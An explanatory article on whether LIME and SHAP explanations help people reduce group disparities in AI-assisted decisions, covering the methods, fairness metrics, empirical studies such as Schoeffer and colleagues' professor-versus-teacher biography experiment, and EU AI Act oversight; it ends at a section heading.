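# Whether LIME and SHAP explanations help people make AI-assisted decisions fairer across groups

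## What LIME and SHAP show and what distributive fairness measures

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model recommends a decision about someone and a person makes the final choice. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and employers use them to sort candidates. Many of these models are too complex to interpret directly, so developers often attach an explanation to each recommendation. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, score each input by how far it pushed that particular prediction up or down. Researchers call these scores a feature-based explanation, or feature attribution. Advocates often also claim that people who see the scores can recognise and correct unfair recommendations, making decisions more equal between groups such as men and women.

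In a typical AI-assisted decision, a loan officer reviewing an application sees that the model recommends refusal. The screen may also show which inputs drove the recommendation. The officer then follows the recommendation or overrides it. Experiments reproduce this arrangement with simpler material. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), participants read short online biographies and decided whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher. All of them saw an AI's recommendation, and some also saw the most influential words highlighted.

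### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only sends inputs to the model and reads the scores it returns, without access to its internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near that case and presents the simple model as the explanation.

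Take a biography that a classifier has labelled "professor". The procedure has four steps.

1. Perturb the case. LIME treats the biography as a list of words, each present or absent, and makes many altered copies by deleting words at random. The number of deletions also varies at random.
2. Query the model. Each altered copy goes through the classifier, which returns a score, here the probability of "professor".
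3. Weight by closeness. Copies that still resemble the original count for more than copies that have lost most of their words.
4. Fit a sparse linear model. LIME looks for a weighted sum of a few words that reproduces the classifier's scores as well as possible, above all on the close copies. The weights in that sum are the attributions.

In symbols, with f for the original model, x for the case and g for a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models, LIME picks

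ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

The term L measures how badly g imitates f near x. For linear explanations it is a weighted squared error over the altered copies,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²,

where z is an altered copy in the form the model reads and z′ is the same copy written as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per word. The weight πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² ) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and the width σ sets how quickly it shrinks. The term Ω penalises complexity. In the version for text, Ω is infinite for any explanation with more than K words, which amounts to a hard limit on length. Solving that problem exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first choose K words with Lasso, a regression technique that drives most weights to zero, and then fit the weights of the chosen words by ordinary least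 squares. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

The user sees the explanation but not how it was computed. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor gets a short list showing that sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge several limits of LIME's explanations. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear summary of it. The features used in the explanation can also be too limited to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tint over the whole picture, which a list of image patches can't express. And a faithful explanation of one case doesn't explain the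 model in general, since an input that matters a great deal overall may hardly matter for a particular applicant, or vice versa.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) produces the same kind of output as LIME but derives it from cooperative game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as members of a team whose joint product is the prediction. SHAP divides that product among the inputs using the Shapley value, a standard rule for fair division. "Fair" here refers to the inputs' shares of the prediction, not to fairness among people.

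The rule needs a score for every partial state of knowledge. Let v(S) be the average score the model would give if one knew only the features in the set S. With no features known, v is the base value, the model's average prediction. With all of them known, it is the actual prediction. The share of feature i among M features is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The right-hand factor is the change in the score when feature i becomes known on top of S. The factorials are less forbidding than they look: they give the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the Shapley value is the average change that a feature brings, taken over every order in which one could reveal the features.

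For example, a loan model might score applicants on income and gender. For one woman, the average score is 0.5 with neither input known, 0.7 with only income known, 0.4 with only gender known, and 0.5 with both known.

| Order of revealing | Change from income | Change from gender |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then gender | 0.5 to 0.7: +0.20 | 0.7 to 0.5: −0.20 |
| Gender first, then income | 0.4 to 0.5: +0.10 | 0.5 to 0.4: −0.10 |
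| Average (the SHAP value) | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The shares add up to the prediction: 0.5 + 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.5. A loan officer who saw only the score of 0.5 would take her for an average applicant. The attribution shows that her above-average income raised the score by 0.15 and her gender lowered it by 0.15.

Lundberg and Lee derive SHAP from three properties. The first, local accuracy, requires the shares to add up exactly. The second, missingness, gives no share to a feature that is absent from the case. The third, consistency, requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Only the Shapley formula satisfies all three.

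LIME with its usual settings does not return Shapley values, as the loan example shows. Suppose LIME fits its line to the same four scores, giving weight 1 to the full application, 1/2 to each copy with one feature removed and 1/4 to the copy with both removed. Income then gets about +0.13 and gender about −0.17, and the line gives the applicant a score of 0.51, compared with the model's 0.5. A different σ would change these numbers. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular weighting makes the regression return exact Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, is in effect LIME with weights that are derived instead of chosen by rule of thumb. Computing Shapley values in practice requires a shortcut like this, because twenty features already have more than a million subsets.

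Most models cannot accept a blank, so to estimate the prediction "if one knew only the features in S", SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from the data and averages the results. Strictly, those values should be typical of people who share the known features. To simplify the computation, Lundberg and Lee allow the assumption that features are independent of one another, which can change the results for the inputs that matter for fairness. Suppose a model uses only income, in a population where women earn less on average. Under the strict definition, learning that the applicant is a woman lowers her expected score, so gender receives a negative share although the model never uses it. Under independence, gender receives exactly zero. Both results are calculated correctly, but the first reflects what an observer could infer from gender about the likely score, while the second reflects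 what the model does with its inputs.

Whichever version a developer uses, the calculation uses the model, the case and some background data about inputs. It doesn't determine whether this applicant would actually repay, or how often the model wrongly refuses women compared with men.

### Fairness as a difference between groups

Distributive fairness is about those quantities. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, borrow the term from organisational psychology, where distributive fairness concerns the outcomes of decisions and procedural fairness the process that leads to them. A deduction for gender is procedural information, while a higher rate of wrongful refusals among women is a distributive fact. Either can occur without the other, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*,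 call ignoring protected attributes ineffective because other inputs can reveal them.

Deck and colleagues also separate group fairness, which requires some form of parity between demographic groups, from individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people. All the measures below are of group fairness, and a made-up set of 200 loan decisions is enough to compute each one.

| Applicants | Number | Approved | Refused |
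|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would repay | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Men who would default | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Women who would repay | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Women who would default | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. If Ŷ = 1 means approval and A is the applicant's group, the condition is Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = women) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = men). The lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so it violates parity, with a difference of 20 percentage points between the approval rates.

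The four-fifths rule compares the same two rates as a ratio. It comes from US employment law, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, but the arithmetic also works for loans. Under the guidelines, federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Here the ratio is 40/60, or about 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Because the threshold is a rule of thumb, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

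Legal support for the rule has weakened recently. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines, and The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Researchers can still compute the ratio regardless of the rule's legal status.

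Approval rates leave out who deserved approval. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified men and unqualified women, so long as the percentages matched. Their alternative compares people with the same true status, which they write as Y, with Y = 1 for those who would repay. Equalized odds requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = women, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = men, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

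Equal opportunity is weaker than equalized odds because it covers only the case y = 1. It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. In the table, the lender approves 48 of the 60 men who would repay (80%) but only 30 of the 50 women who would (60%), so equal opportunity fails. Equalized odds fails too, both because of this gap and because the lender approves 30% of the men who would default but 20% of the women who would.

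Error-rate disparity expresses the same failures as a size. It is the gap between groups in how often people of the same true status get the wrong decision:

- wrongful refusals: 40% of women who would repay, against 20% of men, a disparity of 20 points;
- wrongful approvals: 20% of women who would default, against 30% of men, a disparity of 10 points.

Schoeffer and colleagues measure fairness this way in the biography task, with one disparity for professors mistaken for teachers and another for teachers mistaken for professors. They use absolute values, so each number gives the size of the gap but not which group is worse off.

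Demographic parity and equalized odds can conflict. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) relates the conflict to base rates, meaning the true proportion of positive cases in each group. In the loan table, 60% of men and 50% of women would repay. Suppose the lender satisfies equalized odds and approves a share t of everyone who would repay and a share u of everyone who would default. Its approval rate is then 0.6t + 0.4u for men and 0.5t + 0.5u for women. These are equal only if t = u, which means that applicants who would default are as likely to get a loan as those who would repay. A lender that predicted every outcome correctly would approve 60 men and 50 women, which violates demographic parity. Equalized odds can also conflict with calibration, the requirement that a given score correspond to the same real chance of repayment in each group.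 Hardt and colleagues point out that a calibrated score does not in general satisfy equalized odds. An experimenter who reports that decisions became "fairer" therefore has to name the measure.

The measures also need different data. Checking demographic parity requires only the decisions and people's group memberships, while comparing error rates also requires the correct answer for each case. A bank rarely knows whether the people it turned away would have repaid their loans. Experimenters usually have the correct answers because they choose cases where these are known.

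None of these statistics depends on why the model gave a particular score. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they use only the joint distribution of the decision, the group and, where needed, the true outcome, not the features. A SHAP value, by contrast, is computed from the features and the model, without the true outcome. If the model and its recommendations are fixed, an explanation can change the disparity only by changing which recommendations people override.

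### Following and overriding

Researchers call that behaviour reliance. A recommendation can be right or wrong and a person can follow or override it, which gives four cases.

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| Recommendation wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

The final decision is right in two of them: when the person follows a correct recommendation and, in a choice between two options, when the person overrides an incorrect one. As Schoeffer and colleagues note, the accuracy of the final decisions is therefore the share of correct adherence plus the share of corrective overrides. Since every correct recommendation ends either in correct adherence or in a detrimental override, one can also write

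accuracy of final decisions = accuracy of the AI + corrective overrides − detrimental overrides,

with each term as a share of all cases. Human review raises accuracy only if people override wrong recommendations more often than right ones, counted in cases.

If the 200 loan decisions above are an AI's recommendations, 146 are right and 54 are wrong, an accuracy of 73%. An officer overrides 20 of the 200. Twelve of these overrides are corrective, because the AI was wrong, and 8 are detrimental, because the AI was right. That leaves 138 cases of correct adherence, and accuracy rises to (138 + 12)/200, or 75%.

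The effect on fairness depends on which applicants benefit from the officer's overrides. Suppose the 12 corrective overrides all approve women whom the AI had wrongly refused, while the 8 detrimental ones approve applicants who would default. The wrongful refusal rate among women would fall from 40% (20 out of 50) to 16% (8 out of 50). The rate for men would stay at 20%, so the disparity would shrink from 20 points to 4. If the officer had instead approved the 12 wrongly refused men, the men's rate would have dropped to zero and the disparity would have doubled to 40 points. Accuracy is 75% in both cases. An experiment that reports only accuracy, or only the number of overrides, therefore cannot show whether explanations made decisions fairer.

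Questionnaires about trust or perceived fairness cannot measure distributive fairness, because they record attitudes. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what people do with its recommendations. The two can differ when someone is short of time or unsure of their own judgement. Fairness perception, how fair people say the system is, is also an attitude. *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022) describes how these are connected. An explanation affects how fair the procedure seems, which affects whether people follow or override the recommendations, and their overrides affect the disparity. Any of these steps can fail separately. People may find a model less fair after seeing its explanation and still follow it, or they may override it more often but in the wrong cases.

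### Which comparison answers the question

The question about explanations is then a narrow one. Take people deciding the same cases with the same recommendations, and show the explanation to only some of them. Is the disparity lower among those who see it? If D(with) and D(without) are the disparities in the final decisions of the two groups, the effect of the explanation is

D(with) − D(without),

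and a negative number means that the explanation helped. Random assignment makes the two groups of decision-makers comparable. The recommendations must also be identical, since otherwise a better model could pass for a better explanation. In the biography experiment two different models generated the explanations, and the researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer.

Two other comparisons are common and easy to mistake for this one. The first compares assisted decisions with the AI's own. Suppose the AI alone has a 20-point disparity in wrongful refusals, and officers who see its recommendations reduce it to 12 points, with or without an explanation. It would be true to report that the disparity fell from 20 points to 12 when officers saw explained recommendations, but the reduction came entirely from human review. The comparison can also hide a benefit. If officers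 raise the disparity to 30 points without explanations and to 25 with them, the explanations reduce it by 5 points, even though a bank concerned only with this disparity would do better to let the AI decide alone.

The second baseline compares assisted decisions with those of people working without AI. An employer needs this comparison when deciding whether to introduce a system, but it mixes the effect of the recommendation with the effect of the explanation. Researchers who look for human-AI complementarity, a result better than either the person or the model achieves alone, need the first two baselines. A test of explanations needs the third, people who see the recommendation without the explanation, which is the most easily left out.

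## The case that explanations help people correct unfair recommendations

The case for explanations depends on three steps. The explanation must show that a recommendation rests on an objectionable reason, such as an applicant's gender. The decision-maker must then recognise that the reason is objectionable and override the recommendation in the affected cases. If the model was treating one group worse for that reason, the overrides should narrow the gap between groups.

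### How an explanation could narrow a disparity

In the loan example above, the model refuses 60 women, 20 of whom would have repaid. An officer who sees only the refusals can't tell which 20. SHAP values might help. Suppose one woman's income and repayment record raise her score, but a large deduction for gender takes it below the cut-off. This gives the officer a specific reason to doubt the refusal. To act on it, the officer doesn't have to predict whether she will repay and only needs to know that gender is not an acceptable ground for refusing a loan.

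The argument also relies on people having knowledge that the model lacks. A model trained on past decisions learns whatever patterns helped to predict them, including patterns that a lender may not lawfully use. A loan officer knows which reasons the bank accepts, and may know facts about the applicant that were not in the model's data. Without an explanation, the officer cannot see the basis for a recommendation, and so has little chance of noticing when it depends on a reason the bank does not accept.

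Each step has to work fairly well for the disparity to change much. Suppose the explanation exposes the gender deduction in 80% of the 20 wrongful refusals, officers recognise the problem in 80% of those, and override 80% of the refusals where they recognise it. They would correct 20 × 0.8³, or about 10 refusals. The wrongful refusal rate among women would fall from 40% to about 20%, the same as the men's rate. If each step worked only half the time, officers would correct two or three refusals and the disparity would fall from 20 points to about 15.

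This arithmetic assumes that officers change no other decisions. But a gender deduction could also appear in the file of a woman who would default. Overriding that refusal would bring women's approval rate closer to men's but add a wrong decision. The argument is therefore strongest when objectionable reasons tend to accompany wrong recommendations.

### Who makes the claim

Many researchers in explainable AI support the general idea that explainability can help make AI fairer. Deck and colleagues quote several examples in their survey of the field. Arrieta and colleagues (2020) wrote that explainability can be considered "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness in ML models". Leslie (2019) called understanding a system's logic "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness". Cath (2018) was more cautious and listed explainability among the "possible mechanisms" for making algorithms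 fairer. In a later review, *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, Baker and Xiang (2023) concluded that explainability can be used "to ensure fairness" and is a foundation for every other principle of responsible AI.

Most of these statements leave out who would do what with the explanation, but some are more specific. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) described explanations as an interface "enabling people to identify and address fairness and other issues". Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) came closest to describing the three steps. Their method shows similar cases next to one the model has treated unfairly, so that an expert can "take decision whether to change the prediction or not".

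To find out what researchers were claiming, Deck and colleagues started with 1,003 records, selected 122 articles and followed citations until they had 175. They grouped the statements about fairness into seven claims:

1. Explanations help achieve fairness, in some unspecified sense.
2. They enable people to report on formal fairness, meaning fairness defined by a mathematical criterion.
3. They enable people to analyse the sources of formal unfairness.
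4. They enable people to mitigate formal unfairness.
5. They inform human judgement of fairness.
6. They improve people's perceptions of fairness.
7. They enable people to implement subjective notions of fairness.

The seventh claim is about people using discretion, for example a loan officer who departs from the model's recommendation on moral grounds or because of professional experience. The fifth is about the step before that, when someone judges whether the reasons for the recommendation are acceptable.

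The claim that explanations help decision-makers reduce disparities takes its mechanism from the seventh claim and its standard of success from the fourth. Evidence for the seventh claim alone would not establish it, because someone can act on a subjective notion of fairness and leave the error rates of men and women as far apart as before. Evidence for the fourth alone would not establish it either. That claim concerns measured disparities, but in most of the work that Deck and colleagues describe under it, developers change the model, for instance by removing a sensitive feature and retraining.

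### Whether people recognise an unfair reason

Some experimental evidence supports the second step. Dodge and colleagues trained a simple model to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using records from Broward County, Florida. The inputs were race, age, the seriousness of the charge, prior convictions and juvenile convictions. They recruited 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the fairness of the model's predictions.

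The experiment included two kinds of unfairness. The first affected the whole model. Half the participants saw a model trained on the raw records. It gave being African American a weight of 0.177 towards a prediction of reoffending. The other half saw a model trained on data that the researchers had processed to reduce bias. In that model, the weight was −0.036. The second kind affected individual cases, where the prediction would have changed if the defendant's race had been different. Every participant judged two such cases and four others.

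Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation.

| Style | What participants saw | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs showing the weight of each input | Whole model |
| Demographic | For each category, such as an age group, the share of past defendants with the predicted outcome | Whole model |
| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant's details would have changed the prediction | One case |
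| Case | How many past defendants with identical details had the predicted outcome, or else the most similar defendant | One case |

None of these styles is LIME or SHAP. Like both methods, the influence style scores inputs, but its scores are the same for every defendant. The sensitivity style explains a single prediction, as LIME and SHAP do, but it reports what would change the result and doesn't score every input.

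Participants read each defendant's details and made their own prediction. They then saw the model's prediction with an explanation and rated on a seven-point scale whether the software had made the prediction fairly.

Participants rated the model trained on raw data as less fair overall, so the model-wide problem did affect their judgement, but no explanation style was clearly better than the others at exposing it. They also rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than the rest, and this difference was larger with the two styles that explained a single case. The contrast was clearest between the sensitivity and influence styles (p = 0.02) and weaker in other comparisons between case-level and model-level styles (p = 0.07). Dodge and colleagues concluded that explanations of single cases are more effective for case-specific problems, and suggested combining them with explanations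 of the whole model.

This gives some support to the view that explanations help, because an officer reviewing applications one at a time needs to spot problems in individual cases. A sensitivity explanation makes the problem nearly explicit. One participant who read that the prediction for a defendant depended on race called it "racial profiling".

However, about a third of participants considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime, and they did not rate the model trained on raw data as less fair. The sensitivity style's apparent advantage with that model was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for these prior views. An explanation can therefore show a reason clearly and still have no effect on someone who sees nothing wrong with that reason.

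The experiment did not test the rest of the argument. Participants judged fairness but could not revise their own predictions after seeing the model's, so the results cannot show whether those who gave low ratings would have overridden the model, or in which cases. The experiment also had no group that saw predictions without explanations.

Dodge and colleagues found only 23 cases in which changing a person's race changed the prediction, compared with 992 in which it did not. They showed participants a much higher share of the affected cases than a reviewer would normally see. In ordinary use, a reviewer who overrode the prediction in all of the affected cases would change about 2% of decisions. The effect on the gap between racial groups would depend on how much of the gap came from other inputs.

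### What people correct without explanations

The third step requires people to choose correctly which recommendations to override. Several studies of real decisions suggest that they sometimes can, including child-welfare studies in which the tools gave no explanations. Advocates can reasonably cite this as evidence that human discretion is worth supporting. It also means that explanations have to improve on what people already manage without them.

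Much of the evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the child-welfare agency uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the tool produces a risk score from 1 to 20, and call workers decide whether to "screen in" the report for investigation. The county introduced the tool in 2016 and later found that a technical fault had corrupted some inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families.

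The fault created a natural test of whether people notice errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have produced. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those where the score was too low, but about 30% of the others. Investigators' later decisions suggest these were good choices. The agency offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest.

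Workers were less consistent when the score was too high. They did correct some errors at the top of the scale, where a "mandatory" label meant that they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They screened in 66% of all cases with that label and 57% of those that should not have had it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern for overestimated scores lower on the scale. This matters for fairness because a group that the tool wrongly rates as high-risk benefits only if workers correct overestimates.

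After the tool was introduced, screen-in rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor worsened racial disparities. Workers had become good at catching one kind of error, but this made little difference to the gap between groups.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to their access to the phone call and the original records, and to their experience making these decisions without a score. They were unsure whether explanations would have helped. Seeing the inputs might have helped workers find the fault, but it might also have led them to trust the summary, stop checking the records, and miss more errors.

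Another analysis of the same tool found a larger effect on racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues first published it in 2022. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, comparing workers' decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone.

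| Decisions | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The racial gap in investigation rates was 10.8 points smaller when workers used the tool than it would have been under the tool alone. This is partly because the tool alone would have led to more investigations of both Black and white children, but the relative difference was smaller too. Black children were 16% more likely than white children to be investigated under the workers' decisions, compared with 36% under the tool alone. The racial gap in accuracy, measured against the outcomes that the tool predicts, was also smaller for the workers, at 5.8 points compared with 13.6 for the tool.

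However, the first row of the table shows that workers had nearly the same gap before they had the tool. Their discretion seems to have prevented the tool from widening the gap, but there is little sign that workers and the tool together made decisions more equal than before. The comparison of overall accuracy is also sensitive to errors in the data. Cheng and colleagues originally found the tool alone to be 4.5 points more accurate than the workers using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate.

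A randomised trial in Colorado provides a better comparison with people working unaided. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of child-welfare workers deciding on reports about 4,681 children. For a random selection of households, the teams could consult a risk score from 1 to 20. They knew what kinds of data went into the score but received no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low.

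Without the score, Black children with below-median predicted risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at that level of risk. With the score, the rates were similar. The total number of investigations did not rise, and hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose cases the teams could score, although that estimate is only marginally significant (p = 0.068). Only 170 Black children took part, with as few as 23 in some subgroups, so the size of the racial effect is very uncertain. Across all levels of risk, investigations of Black children fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, but that estimate is imprecise.

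The trial shows that a score can help people reduce a disparity even if they never learn the reasons for the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The teams' notes suggest that the teams also paid more attention to information outside the score, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. A feature-based explanation could not have shown race as a direct reason for a score, because the model did not use race.

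Evidence from hiring is more mixed. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a CV database for people to contact. An AI system first offers them a list of candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so that 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.699 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.854 when they used it and then searched for more candidates.

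The AI's list alone would fail the four-fifths rule, and both of the others would pass. But recruiters chose when to consult the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may reflect the jobs rather than the AI. The ratio also uses all available CVs as its baseline, regardless of who was qualified for each vacancy.

Much of the improvement came from recruiters adding people whom the AI had not recommended. The ratio was 0.791 among the candidates they contacted from the AI's list and 0.876 among those they later found through their own searches. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so they could not simply look for women whom the AI had ranked too low. An explanation attached to each recommended candidate would give recruiters no information about the candidates missing from the list.

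*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect of a recommendation can depend on which model produced it. Participants read eight short biographies and chose the four people who belonged to a given occupation. Some participants saw recommendations from a neural network, and others saw recommendations from a simpler "bag-of-words" model, which uses the words in a biography but ignores their order. Both groups saw the same screen layout, with no explanations.

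The table shows the percentage-point gap between the shares of qualified women and qualified men who were selected. A positive number means a larger share of the women was selected, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Occupation | People alone | Network alone | People with network | Bag-of-words alone | People with bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9* | +11* | +3 | +23* | +15* |
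| Surgeon | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* |
| Teacher | +10* | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 |

With the neural network's advice, people showed no significant gender gap in any of the six occupations tested. With the bag-of-words model's advice, they favoured women as paralegals and men as surgeons, and the surgeon gap had not been significant when people worked alone. The network on its own had significant gaps in three occupations, although Peng and colleagues describe it as unbiased in places, so these results don't establish that a fairer model makes people fairer. For paralegals, people and the network each favoured women on their own, but people using the network's advice had a much smaller gap than either.

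Differences in reliance offer a partial explanation. When the bag-of-words model was wrong about surgeons, participants followed it 81% of the time, compared with 65% for the network and 56% for recommendations chosen at random. Peng and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to accept the simpler model's choices, including the biased ones, because they found them easier to understand. This is speculation, since participants never saw either model's reasons. If it is right, making a model easier to understand could weaken the third step by making people less inclined to override the model.

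These studies are better evidence that human discretion helps than that explanations do. People corrected recommendations when they had another source of information, such as a phone call, a case file or a database to search. LIME and SHAP instead provide information about the model. Experiments like the occupation-prediction study by Schoeffer and colleagues can test whether this helps people decide where to look.

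### Why European law relies on human oversight

Legislators have adopted much of the same reasoning. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used to recruit staff or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to be discriminated against.

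Under the article, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do and to spot malfunctions. They should stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They should also be able to interpret the output correctly, choose not to use it, override it, and stop the system if necessary. The article refers to available interpretation tools and methods, which could include LIME and SHAP.

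These duties closely match the three steps. Lawmakers can't anticipate every unfair recommendation, so they give someone the authority to reject one when it appears. That authority is of little use unless the person can tell which recommendations to reject. Interpretation tools are one of the few things a provider can supply to help them do so.

Under the Act, these requirements were originally due to apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

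Article 14 does not prescribe an explanation method or require evidence that overseers reduce disparities between groups. An organisation could therefore give staff explanations and the power to override the model without checking whether their overrides make outcomes more equal. Deck and colleagues warn that reviewers who lack adequate tools may become what Binns (2022) calls "humans-in-the-loophole", whose presence makes whatever the model recommends seem legitimate.

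## The case that feature explanations are an unreliable tool for fairness

Schoeffer and colleagues tested the argument for explanations directly in their biography experiment by comparing the gap in errors between men and women when people decided with and without explanations. They concluded that feature-based explanations are not a reliable way to improve distributive fairness. The explanations changed how often people overrode the AI but did not make them better at telling its wrong recommendations from its right ones. The gap narrowed or widened depending on which words the explanation highlighted.

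Schoeffer and colleagues had predicted something like this before running the experiment. In a 2022 workshop paper, they warned that explanations can give people a false impression of a model's fairness. People may then follow recommendations they should reject because the model seems fairer than it is, or reject recommendations they should follow because it seems less fair. One reason for concern was that the same prediction can have several honest explanations, which the experiment made use of.

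### Two models with the same answers and different reasons

Telling professors from teachers resembles online recruiting, where recruiters often have to infer someone's occupation from unstructured text. The biographies came from BIOS, a public dataset of about 400,000 online biographies covering 28 occupations, in which pronouns indicate each person's gender. Its professors are 55% men and its teachers are 60% women. A 2019 study of the dataset, led by De-Arteaga, found that classifiers' errors tend to follow such imbalances even when the classifiers are not given pronouns.

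To find out whether the content of an explanation matters, the researchers had to change the explanation while keeping the recommendation the same. So they trained two models on separate lists of words drawn from the 5,000 most common words in the biographies.

- The task-relevant list contained 543 words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". A word qualified if it was more common in the biographies of professors or teachers than in those of any other occupation, among both men and women.
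- The gendered list contained 214 words. To find them, the researchers trained a separate model to predict gender from equal numbers of men and women in each of the two occupations, and kept the most predictive 5% of words. The list included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also proxy features such as "dance", "art" and "engineering".

The two lists had no words in common. For each list, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a model that adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a probability. They chose this simple model so that LIME's explanations would be faithful to it, so the results are unlikely to be due to LIME misreporting how the models made their predictions. The task-relevant model performed better, with an F1 score of 0.87 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.77 for the gendered model.

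The researchers then looked for biographies for which both models predicted the same occupation with similar probabilities. Neither probability could be above 80%, which excluded many easy cases. Of 16,221 biographies not used in training, 690 met these conditions and were 50 to 100 words long. The researchers read all 690, discarded those that were trivial or had unsuitable highlighting, and voted on the remaining 38 to choose the final 14.

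They recruited 600 lay people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned them to three equal groups. One group saw the recommendations without explanations, another saw them with LIME highlighting task-relevant words, and the third saw them with LIME highlighting gendered words. Blue words counted towards "professor" and orange words towards "teacher", with stronger colours for more important words. In one woman professor's biography, for example, the task-relevant version showed "research" in blue and "students" in orange. Participants earned a £0.05 bonus for each correct answer.

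The 14 biographies fell into six types.

| Person | AI recommendation | AI correct? | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman teacher | Teacher | Yes | 3 |
| Woman professor | Teacher | No | 3 |
| Woman professor | Professor | Yes | 1 |
| Man teacher | Teacher | Yes | 1 |
| Man teacher | Professor | No | 3 |
| Man professor | Professor | Yes | 3 |

All six of the AI's errors followed the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers. The researchers left out the opposite errors, such as a woman teacher classified as a professor, because those errors are less likely in practice. They included one woman correctly classified as a professor and one man correctly classified as a teacher, both among the first five biographies, so that participants would not conclude that the AI simply sorted people by gender.

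### No improvement in spotting wrong recommendations

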